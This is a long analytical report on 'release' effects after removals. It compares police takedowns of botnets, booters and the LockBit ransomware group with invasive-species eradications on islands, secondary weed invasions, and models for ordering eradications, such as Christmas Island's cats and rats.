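### Rapper Bot and Aisuru

In August 2025 US authorities charged the alleged operator of Rapper Bot, a botnet for hire, and seized its control servers. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a news site about cybercrime, reports that the operators of a rival botnet, Aisuru, moved quickly to take over the abandoned devices. A Google engineer quoted in Law in Action's *Overlords of the Internet* said that as many as 95,000 devices became available and that Aisuru's operators took more than a quarter of them. Roland Dobbins, an engineer at the network company Netscout, told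 KrebsOnSecurity that even a cleaned device generally picks up a new infection within minutes of going back online.

This is a clear case of release, but Aisuru was already growing. In May 2025, three months before the charges, it launched an attack of 6.35 trillion bits per second, and days later one of more than 11 trillion. By October the record was 29.6 trillion. A quarter of 95,000 devices is about 24,000, or 8% of the roughly 300,000 Aisuru was thought to control. Unless those devices had unusually fast connections, they cannot account for most of the growth. Aisuru's operators had also allegedly broken into a router maker's update server in April and used it to spread their malware.

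These records describe the largest single attacks. They don't show whether all botnets together did more harm after Rapper Bot had gone.

In March 2026 authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany dismantled the infrastructure of Aisuru and three other botnets at once, as KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports. The operators had hijacked more than three million devices, according to the US Department of Justice. Acting against all four botnets together made it harder for any one operator to take over the others' machines, but a newcomer could still take any that remained vulnerable. Cleaning up infected machines can take years. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) notes that millions of computers still carried the Conficker malware years after defenders had cut its operators off from them.

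### Services that sell attacks

The best measurements are of booters. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used decoy machines that record attempts to use them in attacks, along with the running totals that booters publish on their websites. It compared weekly attacks with the number predicted from the season and the long-term trend. Vu and colleagues later did the same with more sources of data. The first three rows of the table come from the 2019 study and the last two from Vu and colleagues.

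| Date | What closed | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | The booter section of HackForums, a hacking forum | 30% | 13 weeks |
| April 2018 | Webstresser, the largest booter | 21% | 3 weeks |
| December 2018 | Seven booters, including two of the three largest | 32% | 10 weeks |
| December 2022 | 48 booters, about half of those operating | 20–40% | About 6 weeks |
| May 2023 | 11 booters | No clear fall | – |

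The December 2018 action provides the best evidence of release among booters. The one large booter that survived ended up with about 60% of the market, but the whole market had shrunk, so its share could have risen without any growth. Suppose it had carried out 30 of every 100 attacks before the action, and the total then fell to 68. Without growing, it would have had 44% of the market. To reach 60%, it would have had to carry out about 41 attacks, an increase of more than a third. Its true starting share may have been different, and some of its growth might have happened anyway, because booter attacks had been increasing since early 2017.

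Some smaller booters also gained displaced customers, but the influx could overwhelm them and stop their services from working. Growth in attacks resumed in March 2019, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name.

The police action probably did cause the fall. Attacks on targets in the United States dropped by 49%, but attacks on targets in France hardly changed. Collier and colleagues suggest that the large French-language booter market insulated France, which would make it roughly equivalent to an untreated site in an ecological experiment. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) measured traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers and also found a temporary reduction, though a smaller one, possibly because the study did not adjust for the season.

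When police closed Webstresser eight months earlier, the two biggest remaining booters were largely unaffected, and several small ones disappeared. Collier and colleagues think the small ones had been reselling Webstresser's attacks, so they depended on it as well as competing with it. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge for the Dutch police leading the operation.

In December 2022 police closed far more booters, but the big survivors kept growing at about their previous rate instead of taking over the closed booters' customers, and the market recovered through new, small booters. Of the 48 seized booters, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, but their new sites attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones, so they account for only part of the recovery. Some of the apparent newcomers may have been run by the same people as the seized booters. Vu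 and colleagues identified returning booters mainly from announcements in their chat channels, so they could have missed operators who quietly started again under unrelated names.

It is unclear why the large booters gained in 2018 but not in 2022. In the later campaign, the UK's National Crime Agency also set up fake booters, which showed anyone who registered a warning that the attacks were illegal. The agency wanted customers to worry that the next booter they tried might belong to the police. This worry may have made them less willing to switch, but the study cannot separate its effect from those of other differences between the two campaigns.

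The size of the 2022 fall is also uncertain, with estimates from the four statistical models ranging from 13% to 43%. In two of the four datasets, attacks had also dropped significantly around Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable seizure, so the police action may explain only part of the 2022 fall. By May 2023 operators were better prepared. All 11 booters seized that month returned, nine of them for the second time.

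Reducing the number of customers avoids release because it leaves less business for every booter. Closing the HackForums section worked partly this way, since customers had used it to find and compare services. The closure had the longest effect in the table, although police did not shut down any booters.

The National Crime Agency also bought search advertisements from December 2017 to June 2018, warning young people in Britain who looked for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while those on American targets continued to rise. Growth in Britain resumed within a few months of the campaign's end. In the equations for rats and mice, the advertising would be like reducing the food for both species instead of killing only the rats.

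Police have continued to seize booters. They took down 27 in December 2024, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that they took down 53 web domains in April 2026. In ecological terms, these repeated takedowns are control rather than eradication.

### LockBit and its affiliates

In February 2024 an international police operation took over the systems of LockBit, then the most widely used ransomware service. LockBit had accounted for 24% of claimed attacks worldwide in 2023, according to *Ransomware Attacks Surge in 2023; Attacks on Healthcare Sector Nearly Double* (2024) by CTIIC, a US intelligence centre that tracks cyber threats. Police seized the system that affiliates used to build attacks and the website where they threatened to publish stolen data. They also obtained LockBit's source code and information on its 194 affiliates.

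By May, monthly LockBit attacks in the UK had fallen by 73% and the number of active affiliates had dropped to 69, according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. These figures come from the agency that led the operation, so they need checking against other evidence. *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, by Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, applies a framework to LockBit, the Emotet botnet and two other cases, and warns against equating publicity with impact.

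Figures from criminals' own websites are unreliable too. The National Crime Agency found that LockBit used its replacement site to list old victims and claim credit for attacks carried out with other ransomware. But LockBit did survive. A leaked database analysed in *Inside LockBit* records its affiliates and victims from December 2024 to April 2025.

RansomHub gained more than any of LockBit's other rivals. In the first half of 2024, it accounted for 6% of attacks outside the United States, against LockBit's 22%, according to CTIIC's *Worldwide Ransomware Attacks as of June 2024 Consistent With Previous Year* (2024). CTIIC's *Worldwide Ransomware, 2024* (2025) reports that each had about 13% over the whole year, and that use of RansomHub rose by 66% in the second half. These figures do not show whether RansomHub was already growing before police acted against LockBit.

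Police had also disrupted another leading group, ALPHV/BlackCat, in December 2023, and it shut down the following March. RansomHub may have benefited from the decline of both LockBit and ALPHV/BlackCat.

Whether this counts as release or displacement depends on whether one counts groups or people. Affiliates are a resource for ransomware developers, so a group that recruits LockBit's former affiliates gains from a competitor's collapse, which is release. But if the same affiliates attack the same number of victims with different software, the number of people committing the crime has not grown. CTIIC reports that after the police action, criminals created new ransomware, renamed what they had, or switched to existing brands such as Akira and Play. Without tracking individual affiliates, it is impossible to say how much of RansomHub's growth came from former LockBit affiliates.

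### Whether total harm fell

CTIIC counted 5,289 ransomware attacks in 2024, up 15% from 4,591 in 2023, after a 77% increase the year before. It credits law enforcement with the slower growth, but growth might have slowed anyway after such a steep rise. Dark Reading's *How Law Enforcement's Ransomware Strategies Are Evolving* reports a 16% fall in listed victims between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2024, even though there were more groups. CTIIC's totals for the same periods show no such fall.

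Payments give stronger evidence of a benefit. Ransom payments reported by US financial institutions fell from about $1.1 billion in 2023 to $734 million in 2024, according to *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency. The number of reported incidents fell only slightly, from 1,512 to 1,476, so the average per incident fell by about a third, from roughly $730,000 to $500,000. The median payment fell by just 11%, which suggests that much of the drop came from fewer very large payments.

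One possible reason is that the groups that took over were less effective at extortion. FinCEN's totals for 2022 to 2024 allow a rough comparison.

| Ransomware | Incidents | Total payments | Average per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 353 | $395 million | $1.12 million |
| LockBit | 353 | $252 million | $0.72 million |
| Akira | 376 | $121 million | $0.32 million |

On these averages, Akira's users would need to carry out more than twice as many attacks to collect what LockBit's users did, and about three and a half times as many to match ALPHV's. Replacing one group with a less damaging one can therefore reduce total harm even if the number of attacks stays the same, by the same reasoning as the break-even number of rats on an island. The averages are rough, because a few very large ransoms can skew them and users who move to Akira may bring the skills that made LockBit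 profitable.

The police may also not be responsible for the whole drop in payments. Reported payments also fell in 2022, before either operation, then rose by 77% in 2023, and the 2024 total was still higher than in 2022. The reports include attempted payments and miss payments that no financial institution noticed. They also measure only money, and a ransomware attack on a hospital can do great harm even if nobody pays.

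## How often removal backfires, and what predicts it

Ecologists write about places like Macquarie Island and Seadrift Lagoon because something went wrong there. An uneventful rat eradication is less likely to be published, so the well-documented cases make backfiring look more common than it is. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 eradications backfire, and that researchers publish results from 60% of those but only 15% of the others. Journals would then contain 30 eradications that backfired and about 142 that didn't. A reader would conclude that about one in six backfires, when the true figure is one in twenty.

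A better method is to start from a list of eradications and check what happened after each one. Several teams have tried this, working from incomplete records.

### Counts from island eradications

Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration*, counted 1,550 attempts to eradicate invasive vertebrates on 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. The success rate was 88%, excluding unfinished attempts and islands that the animals later reinvaded. A later paper, *Decadal change in seabird‐driven isotopes on islands with differing invasion histories*, gives more than 1,500 successes on over 960 islands, but this figure is so close to the 1,550 attempts that it may include failures.

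Success here means only that the target animal is gone. In *Invasive mammal eradication on islands results in substantial conservation gains*, Jones, Holmes and colleagues (2016) studied native animals in the eight countries with the most eradications. They found that 251 eradications on 181 islands had benefited 596 populations of 236 species. Eight populations of seven species had suffered lasting harm, though the team expects four of those populations to recover fully. By these figures, 1.3% of the populations with a reported response were worse off.

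That percentage is probably too low. People moved about 240 of the 596 populations to the islands. The survival of these populations shows that the islands had become safer, but not that the animals already there benefited. Excluding the moved populations raises the share harmed to about 2%. The count also leaves out plants, which suffered most of the damage on Macquarie.

The count can also miss harm that managers later repaired. Its successes include Cook's petrel and the island fox, which both qualified for a lower category of extinction risk after the eradications. That result does not show that the petrel bred poorly for two decades between the removal of the cats and the removal of the rats.

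Many islands also had no other invasive mammal that could surge. Jones and colleagues identified 134 islands where highly threatened animals breed and managers had eradicated an invasive mammal. Of these, 71 had no invasive vertebrates left, 49 still had between one and nine invasive mammal species, and the status of the other 14 was unknown. The study does not report results separately for those 49, so it doesn't show how often removal backfires when managers have to leave another invader behind.

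*Seabird population changes following mammal eradications on islands* (Brooke, Bonnaud and colleagues, 2017) found a larger share of declines. Of 181 seabird populations on 61 islands, 151 grew after eradication, 23 (about 13%) shrank and seven did not change. The declines could have had any cause, including fishing and food shortages at sea, and the team did not have enough data from islands without eradications to separate those causes from the eradications.

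Their method also misses some relevant effects. Where managers removed several invaders over a long period, the team measured population growth from the year the last one was removed, which excludes the years when a release would have done its damage. Populations grew faster where managers had eradicated several invasive mammals during the same project. That supports removing all of them where possible, but the team could not find enough data to test whether leaving an invader behind slows recovery.

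Most eradications are missing from all these results because nobody published what happened afterward. Segal, Whitsed and Massaro (2021), in *Review of the reporting of ecological effects of rodent eradications*, found quantitative monitoring results for 10% of successful rodent eradications in Australia and 19% in New Zealand. Schweizer, Jones and Holmes (2016), in *Literature Review and Meta-Analysis of Vegetation Responses to Goat and European Rabbit Eradications*, could use only 23 studies, although managers had completed more than 200 such eradications. Plant cover and the number of plant species rose more often than they fell, but few of the studies separated native plants from introduced ones, so a spread of introduced plants could count as recovery.

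The missing results could bias the estimate in either direction. Researchers may be more eager to publish surprises, but a surge of mice or weeds can go unnoticed because nobody returned to look. The counts are good evidence that lasting harm to native animals is uncommon after island eradications, but much weaker evidence of how often another invader increases.

### Weed control backfires more often

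Controlling an invasive plant usually seems to lead to an increase in other invasive plants. In *Secondary invasion*, Pearson, Ortega and colleagues (2016) combined 60 cases from 38 studies around the world. Control greatly reduced the target weed, but native plants increased only weakly. Other introduced plants increased about twice as much as native plants, and 89% of the introduced species that increased were already classed as noxious or invasive by authorities or researchers.

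The greater the reduction in the target weed, the more the other weeds increased, as we would expect if removing the target freed them from competition. Neither the control method nor the target's growth form explained how much the other weeds increased. Side effects of the treatment, such as disturbed soil, may still have helped some weeds. Only 29% of the 168 studies examined had measured the rest of the plant community well enough to detect a secondary invasion.

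The effect can also take time to appear. *Secondary Invasions of Noxious Weeds Associated with Control of Invasive Tamarix* (González, 2017) found that some weeds kept spreading as the canopy of Tamarix, a group of introduced shrubs, opened up. Weed species responded differently, so a survey soon after treatment could miss the ones that matter most.

Weed control may backfire more often than island eradication because other weeds are usually growing nearby and can use the same ground, while an island may have only one or two invasive mammals. If this explanation is right, the number of invaders that could replace the target predicts the risk better than the average backfire rate across all removals.

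### Do native species do better with one invader than with two?

Ballari, Kuebbing and Nuñez (2016), in *Potential problems of removing one invasive species at a time*, asked this question about vertebrates. Their search returned 403 articles, but only eight compared native species when two invaders were present and when one had been removed. These studies provided 128 observations.

To combine measurements as different as growth and survival, the team used a standard measure called Hedges' d:

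d = J × (average with one invader − average with two invaders) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individual results vary, and J is a small correction for studies with few samples. A negative d means the native species did worse with one invader than with two.

In every group the team examined, the average effect (d) was either negative or too close to zero to tell its direction. It was −0.13 where the removed invader was a carnivore and −0.06 where it was a herbivore, though the interval for herbivores included zero. These effects are small. If young native fish weighed 100 grams on average, with a standard deviation of 20 grams, a d of −0.13 would make them 2.6 grams lighter with one invader than with two.

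Ballari and colleagues suggest that invaders interfere with each other, so each does less harm when the other is present. That could explain why removing one brings little benefit. But 83% of the observations involve two carnivores, and about 85% come from freshwater or wetlands, mostly in North America, so we can learn little from them about removing a cat that eats rabbits or a goat that eats weeds.

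Only 19 observations come from islands, and these appear to be the same 19 that concern mammals, for which the average was −0.25. That is closer to the cases on Macquarie and Little Barrier, but it seems to come from just three studies.

The studies also compared treatments rather than following real eradications. Some measured the growth and social behaviour of young salmon. Such an experiment can show that two invaders interfere with each other, but not whether one would multiply in the ten years after the other was removed. The 128 observations are not fully independent either, because each study measured several things. The team repeated the analysis with fewer measurements and got similar results, but that does not increase the number of studies.

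The meta-analysis therefore gives good reason to doubt that removing one of two invaders automatically helps native species. But it does not estimate how often eradications backfire, and the team expects that removing a single invader helps in some circumstances.

### Places where the expected release did not happen

Castle and colleagues tested in Australia whether foxes, feral cats and goannas (large lizards) increase when dingoes disappear. Farmers put dingo-proof fences around two areas, Morven and Tambo, and killed the dingoes inside. For four to five years, the team counted animal tracks on sand plots inside and outside the fences.

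At Morven, farmers reported removing 354 dingoes in the first year after the fence closed, and dingo tracks inside it then became undetectable. Foxes, cats and goannas did not increase inside the fence relative to outside. This was a fairer test than earlier experiments in unfenced areas, where new dingoes soon replaced the dead ones.

Tambo adds little evidence, because dingoes declined more slowly inside its fence than outside. At Morven, foxes and cats left so few tracks throughout the study that a modest increase would have been hard to detect. Farmers there also laid poisoned bait at least twice a year, and Castle and colleagues note that predator control programmes in Australia target foxes and cats as well as dingoes. The bait might therefore have prevented a release. The experiment is still good evidence that killing dingoes the way farmers do need not produce a surge of smaller predators.

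Evidence from Terceira, in the Azores, is weaker. In *Nest predation of Cory's shearwater Calonectris borealis (Aves, Procellariiformes) by introduced mammals*, Lamelas-Lopez, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) used cameras to watch 35 seabird nests for one breeding season. Predators destroyed nine nests, and rats probably destroyed eight of those. Cat activity did not help explain rat activity at the nests, which fits earlier evidence that food limits predators in the Azores. An earlier study on Corvo, another Azorean island, found that more nests survived where rats were more active, perhaps because the rats gave cats something else to eat.

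Nobody removed any cats on Terceira, so the survey there cannot show what would happen to rats without them. Cats may gather where there are many rats and also reduce their numbers, and these two effects could cancel out in a survey. The result is still a reason not to assume that cats suppress rats everywhere.

Control often fails to release other species because it does not reduce the target for long. Conner and Morris (2015), in *Impacts of Mesopredator Control on Conservation of Mesopredators and Their Prey*, compiled removal records from 66 sites. Trappers and hunters caught about as many foxes, raccoons and coyotes in the last year as in the first, probably because animals from the surrounding land replaced those killed. Catches of smaller predators, such as weasels, declined. Few of the studies recorded how much effort trappers and hunters made, so the comparison assumes that their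 effort stayed about the same. If the target's numbers barely fall, its competitors and prey gain little, but the native animals that managers want to protect also gain little.

Successful control can still release a competitor. *Unexpected involvement of a second rodent species* (Lambert, Carlisle and colleagues, 2021) describes four years of rat poisoning in a colony of Manx shearwaters on Rum, next to Canna in the Hebrides. The researchers switched the treated and untreated sites after two years, which helps rule out differences between the sites. The poison kept rat activity low, but wood mice became more active and the shearwaters raised no more chicks than they did without poisoning. People probably brought the mice to Rum by accident, and the researchers had not expected them to matter. Tracks were scarce, with rats marking fewer than 2% of the tracking plates, so the evidence is suggestive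 at best.

### A release that may have done little harm

An increase in another predator does not always hurt its prey much. More than a century ago, people took weka, flightless birds native to New Zealand, to several small islands off its south coast. Weka eat the eggs and chicks of tītī, or sooty shearwaters. On Taukihepa, the largest of these islands, ship rats ate weka eggs or chicks and probably competed with adult weka for food until managers eradicated the rats in 2006. Weka have since become much more numerous.

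Carpenter, Fletcher and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a native avian predator (weka; Gallirallus australis) and colony density*, followed 126 tītī nests at five sites, three of them with weka. They found no clear difference in breeding success between sites with and without weka. Cameras recorded weka taking chicks, but some of those chicks might have died anyway. Very large colonies may also have more birds than weka can eat.

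The rat eradication probably did cause weka to increase, but it is very uncertain whether tītī are worse off. At Parekiore, the site on Taukihepa with the most weka activity, only 39% of tītī nests succeeded, compared with more than 80% at the other two weka sites. People hunt weka at those two sites but not at Parekiore. The average for the two Taukihepa sites was 62%, down from 81% in 2003, before the eradication. However, each figure comes from a single year, and tītī breeding varies a good deal with conditions at sea.

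### The cases compared

The table compares the main cases from earlier sections. "Unclear" under "Foreseen?" means the evidence does not show whether anyone predicted the effect.

| Place or system | Removed | What rose | Mechanism | Delay | Foreseen? | Repaired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macquarie | Cats | Rabbits | Loss of a predator, a failing virus and regrown food | Rise began before the last cat died; peak five years after | Yes, but not its size | Yes, by eradicating the rabbits |
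| Little Barrier | Cats | Probably rats | Mesopredator release | Unclear; not visible by 1981–82 | No | Yes, by eradicating the rats |
| New Zealand forests | Possums | Rats | Competitor release | Within two years at some sites | Models had pointed to stoat control instead | No |
| Tawharanui | Rats and larger predators | Mice | Mainly competitor release | Within six years | Unclear | No |
| Santa Cruz, California | Pigs | No population; two eagles ate more foxes | Prey switching | By the second year | Yes | Largely prevented, by catching most eagles first |
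| Santa Cruz, California | Sheep | Introduced grasses | Less grazing | About three years | Unclear | Partly, as native plants recover |
| Sarigan | Goats and pigs | A vine | Less grazing | Within three years | No | Not by 2000 |
| Santiago | Goats | Blackberry | Less grazing, or the spread of a new arrival | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Raoul | Rats | Black passionfruit | Rats no longer eat its seeds and seedlings | Two years | Partly | No; weeding continues |
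| Seadrift Lagoon | Adult green crabs | Young green crabs | Overcompensation | Sixth year | In general models, not for this lagoon | Partly; trapping continues |
| Botnets | Rapper Bot | Aisuru | Competitor release | Almost none | Unclear | Partly, by dismantling Aisuru |

Many of these increases appeared within about three years, so a few years of monitoring would catch a good share of them. It would miss a surge like the one at Seadrift, where the first five years looked like progress. Lasting repair depended mainly on whether managers could remove the second invader. They could eradicate rabbits and rats from whole islands, but no comparable method exists for a vine with seeds all over the forest.

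The table has no case in which managers reduced the rats and left the cats, but Floreana, in the Galápagos, comes close. *Control mammalian predators on islands for seabirds*, from Conservation Evidence, reports that 31% of dark-rumped petrel nests there produced a fledgling in 1981–82. Rat control began in 1983, and the share rose to 72% in 1984, then fell to 23% in 1985 as feral cats took more of the young. It recovered to 70–80% after managers controlled the cats too. The cats may have turned to petrels because they could no longer find enough rats, but there was no untreated island for comparison.

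### Which signs were visible beforehand

The table cannot show which signs predict trouble, because nearly all of its cases went wrong or seemed likely to. Identifying those signs would require comparing these cases with removals that had the same signs but turned out well. Ascension Island, like Little Barrier, had both cats and rats, yet its rats did not increase after the cats were gone. A second invader that the first one eats is a reason to expect a release, but doesn't make one certain.

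Still, managers could have found that sign in most of these places. The rabbits on Macquarie and the rats on Little Barrier were obvious, and botanists had recorded the vine on Sarigan almost twenty years before the goats were removed. The diet of the species being removed can then show which of the remaining species are likely to benefit. On Palmyra Atoll, in the Pacific, introduced coconut palms spread quickly once managers had eradicated the rats that ate their seeds. *An invasive appetite* puts the cost of controlling the palms at more than $2.2 million, some of which managers could have saved by starting before the eradication. It uses the diet of mice on Sand Island, also in the Pacific, to predict which introduced plants would spread if managers eradicated the mice.

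Nearby islands without the invader can also show what to expect. On Hawadax, in Alaska, ecologists predicted that removing the rats would let shorebirds return and eat the small animals that graze on seaweed. *Indirect effects of invasive rat removal result in recovery of island rocky intertidal community structure* reports that eleven years after the eradication, the grazers had declined and seaweed had spread, much as on islands that had no rats. This indirect effect was of the same general kind as the one on Macquarie, but it was welcome.

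Managers could also have checked whether the other limits on the second invader would last. On Macquarie, for example, rabbit control depended on a virus from one supplier. A poison that kills rats but not mice is another warning sign, and laboratory tests like those on Lord Howe Island can reveal it before anyone spreads bait.

The strength of an effect is much harder to predict. Stomach contents show that stoats eat rats, but no one could have predicted from them that removing possums from New Zealand's forests would increase rats more than removing stoats would. Managers on Little Barrier also could not have learned from a survey how many more eggs the rats would take near the summit, or whether a run of poor years at sea would follow the removal.

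## Choosing the order of removal

Managers seldom know how strongly the invaders on an island affect one another, but they still have to decide which to remove first. When one invader eats another, managers can remove both together, start with the predator, start with the prey, or remove one while keeping the other's numbers low.

### Four ways to proceed

Removing all the invaders at once leaves none behind to benefit. But according to Veitch and Clout, an eradication can succeed only if it puts every animal at risk, kills them faster than they breed and keeps new ones from arriving. An operation against three species has to meet those conditions for each. Macquarie's managers could do so because rabbits, rats and mice all ate the same pellets, though Springer reports that the operation ran from 2006 to 2014. On Christmas Island, managers are eradicating the cats, but crabs interfere with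 traps and poison bait for rats. *Act for the best, prepare for the worst* (Willacy, Legge and McDonald-Madden, 2025) reports that rat eradication is not currently considered feasible there.

A single poisoning can sometimes kill both a predator and its prey, because rats eat the bait and cats die from eating the rats. Veitch and Clout describe this as a deliberate method, and managers who use it don't have to choose which species to remove first. It should work best when the cats are eating mainly rodents, as they did on Little Barrier in August, while the petrels were at sea. A cat that lives on seabirds may never eat a poisoned rat, so trappers would still need to look for survivors. Native scavengers can also die from eating poisoned prey, as gulls, giant petrels and skuas did on Macquarie.

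Removing the predator first stops it from killing native animals and leaves no hungry predators to switch prey later. That is why managers on Santa Cruz caught most of the eagles before anyone shot the pigs. But the predator's prey may then increase, and this order is impractical if the predator is very hard to catch when food is plentiful.

Removing the prey first can solve that problem, because hungry animals are easier to bait. In *Recent advances of quantitative modeling to support invasive species eradication on islands*, Baker and Bode note that feral cats in dry parts of Australia eat baits only when hungry, generally during droughts. But hungry cats have more reason to hunt native animals, as they may have done on Floreana after managers began controlling rats. Removing the prey first is therefore safest when the predator can't reach the native species, for instance while seabirds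 are away.

The remaining option is to eradicate one invader while controlling the other. It suits islands where managers can keep the second species scarce but can't yet eradicate it. Macquarie's managers planned to eradicate cats while controlling rabbits with a virus, but the plan failed when the virus ran out. The control has to last until managers can eradicate the second species, which may take decades.

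### The best schedule on a limited budget

Bode, Baker and Plein (2015), in *Eradicating down the food chain*, worked out whether managers who can afford to remove only one species quickly should concentrate their money on it or divide it. They modelled an island where an invasive predator eats two kinds of prey, one invasive and one found only there. The managers in the model want to eradicate both invaders without losing the native species. The researchers used control theory, the mathematics of steering a changing system towards a goal, to find the best way to divide a limited budget over time.

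The best schedule spends all the money on removing the predator at first and later moves it to removing the invasive prey. Ideally the shift is gradual, but a sudden switch does almost as well. Targeting both species from the start is much worse. The team found the same schedule was best when it applied the model to California's Channel Islands, and concluded that it suits any island with this food web, whatever the species.

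A hypothetical island shows why the order matters. It has 10 predators, 1,000 invasive prey animals and 250 native ones. In a year, the only team can remove five predators, 500 invasive prey animals, or half as many of each. Each predator kills 10 prey animals a year, taking invasive and native prey in proportion to their numbers. To keep the arithmetic simple, the invaders don't breed, no predator starves, births keep the native population at 250, and each year's kills depend on the numbers at the start of that year. Removing all the predators and invasive prey takes four years in any order.

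| Schedule | Native animals killed by predators | Killed by invasive prey, at 0.1 each per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator first | 30 | 350 | 380 |
| Both together | 68 | 250 | 318 |
| Prey first | 203 | 150 | 353 |

If the invasive prey do no harm themselves, only the first column of deaths matters, and removing the predator first is clearly best. Removing the prey first is worst because the predators then have only native animals to eat. Of the 203 deaths, 150 occur in the last two years.

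The result changes if the invasive prey are rats that eat eggs and chicks. Suppose each rat kills an average of 0.1 native animals a year. Removing both species together is then the best schedule, and removing the predators first is the worst, because it leaves all 1,000 rats in place for three years. In this example, removing the predators first is best when each rat kills fewer than about 0.04 native animals a year, and removing the prey first is best above about 0.14. Real rats would also multiply once the predators were gone, which would make removing the predators first even worse.

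Baker and Bode make a similar distinction based on the modelling research. They advise removing the predator first when the two invaders are a predator and its prey. When the invaders are a large predator and a smaller one that both eat the native species, they generally advise removing both together. They say it is still unclear how well these rules apply to more complicated food webs.

Macquarie shows what such a simple model can miss. The cats ate both rabbits and native seabirds, so the schedule would have put cats first and rabbits later, the order managers followed. That schedule would have been good for the seabirds. But the only native species in the model is one that the predator eats, so the model could not have predicted the damage to the plants.

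### Models that use only signs

Ecologists can model many more species if they leave out numbers. Qualitative network models use only the plus and minus signs on a food-web diagram to work out which populations should rise or fall after a lasting change, such as a removal. In *Exploring ecological shifts using qualitative modelling*, Marzloff recommends this analysis as a first approach to systems where people know how the species live but have taken few measurements.

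When two effects oppose each other, their signs alone don't determine the net effect. Suppose cats eat rats and mice, and rats suppress mice. Removing the cats helps the mice directly but also leaves more rats to suppress them, so mice could increase or decrease.

A few numbers can settle it. Let each cat lower the number of rats by p and, through its own hunting, the number of mice by q. Each rat lowers the number of mice by b, as in the equations for New Zealand's forests. Removing C cats then changes the number of mice by

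C × (q − b × p)

If 10 cats each keep the number of rats down by 50 (p) and the number of mice down by 30 (q), removing the cats adds 500 rats. If each additional rat reduces the number of mice by 0.4 (b), mice increase by 10 × (30 − 20), or 100. If b is 0.8, mice decrease by 10 × (40 − 30), also 100. The diagram is the same in both cases, so a manager who wanted to know whether to prepare for more mice would need to measure how strongly rats suppress them.

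With more species, dozens of effects may act on one population, some raising it and others lowering it. Dambacher, Li and Rossignol, in *Qualitative predictions in model ecosystems*, give more weight to a prediction when fewer effects oppose one another. In simplified form, if eight effects would raise the mice and two would lower them, the weight is the difference, six, divided by the total, ten, which is 0.6. In the example with cats there is one of each, so the weight is zero.

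Another way to deal with uncertainty is to build many versions of the food web and see how often each result appears. *Qualitative modelling of invasive species eradication on subantarctic Macquarie Island* (Raymond, McInnes and colleagues, 2011) did this for the eradication of rabbits, rats and mice, which was already under way. In the models, removing only one or two of the three generally left the survivors harming native species. When all three were removed, the tall tussock grass and the seabirds recovered.

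The models also showed that mice might survive the operation, and that redpolls and starlings, two non-native birds that had reached the island by themselves, might increase and affect its plants and small invertebrates. Pyper's *Subantarctic islands in the spotlight* reports that mice survived in nearly half of the scenarios that targeted all three species. One reason was that the rats, once removed, would no longer suppress the mice.

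The operation did eradicate the mice. That does not show that the models were wrong, since they had allowed for success in more than half of the scenarios. The "nearly half" figure was a share of the models the team chose to build, not a nearly 50% chance that the mice would survive. The signs and links in those models capture little about practical matters such as how thickly the helicopters spread the bait. The modelling result was most useful as a reason to plan the baiting with mice in mind and to keep looking for them afterwards.

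### How many rats can Christmas Island's tropicbirds withstand?

*Predicting the ecosystem-wide impacts of eradication with limited information* (Han, Kristensen and colleagues, 2020) used a probabilistic version of this approach. The same researchers had recommended controlling Christmas Island's rats at the same time as its cats, which would be safe but expensive, and perhaps unnecessary. Plein and colleagues therefore designed their estimate of 77 rats per cat as a trigger for rat control. Managers would count the rats while removing the cats, and begin controlling rats only if they increased too much.

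In the model, the tropicbirds are equally likely to be better or worse off at exactly 77 extra rats for each cat removed, so cautious managers would choose a lower number. It is hard to say how much lower, because the limit of 1,607 rats on an island without cats has a 95% interval from 103 to 5,910.

Even the central figure is hard to apply to the whole island. It amounts to one rat per eight hectares, and Christmas Island probably has more rats than that already. In the model, tropicbird eggs and chicks make up 6% of every rat's diet, which can't be true of rats that live far from any nest. A count of rats around the colonies would be a better trigger.

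Knowing how many rats do as much damage as one cat could also help managers divide a budget. Plein and colleagues give an example in which halving the number of cats costs twice as much as halving the number of rats. They say managers should spend the money on cats if one cat does as much damage as 77 rats, but on rats if one cat does as much damage as 30. By the same reasoning, both recommendations hold only if the island has between about 15 and 38 rats for each cat. With more rats than that, controlling rats is the better choice in either case.

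Willacy and colleagues later used field data to ask how many nests the birds could lose to rats. By then managers had reduced the island's cats by about 80%. An average of 69% of monitored nests failed before cat control began, and 37% failed afterwards. Cameras recorded slightly more rat activity at the nests, but rats took no more eggs and chicks than before. Rats caused 6% or 7% of nests to fail in the earlier studies that measured this, none in 2017 and 6% in 2018. So the large reduction in cats had not led to a harmful release of rats, at least in those years.

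To find out how much worse things could get, the team ran a population viability analysis, which simulates births and deaths over many years with random variation. They ran each scenario 1,000 times over 100 years. With 30% of nests lost to rats, the tropicbirds still increased. At 40%, they declined by about 1% a year and died out within a century in 64% of the runs. At 70%, fewer than 50 birds remained after 17 years.

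Willacy and colleagues recommend starting rat control if losses to rats stay above 40% for several years, such as five, or reach 60% once. Until then, managers can continue removing cats without controlling rats everywhere. They should have time to respond, because tropicbirds are long-lived and rats take only their eggs and chicks. Even if losses pass these thresholds, the team expects extinction to take more than 15 years.

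A rough calculation from the study's figures suggests the trigger should be lower. If 79% of adults breed and each pair lays about one egg, 100 adults produce about 41 eggs a year. Fourteen of those adults die each year, and 74% of one-year-olds survive to breeding age, so 19 of the 41 eggs must produce a one-year-old to replace the adults that die. This means about 54% of nests can fail without the population shrinking. Causes other than rats already make 34% of nests fail, which leaves about 20% for rats, half the published limit.

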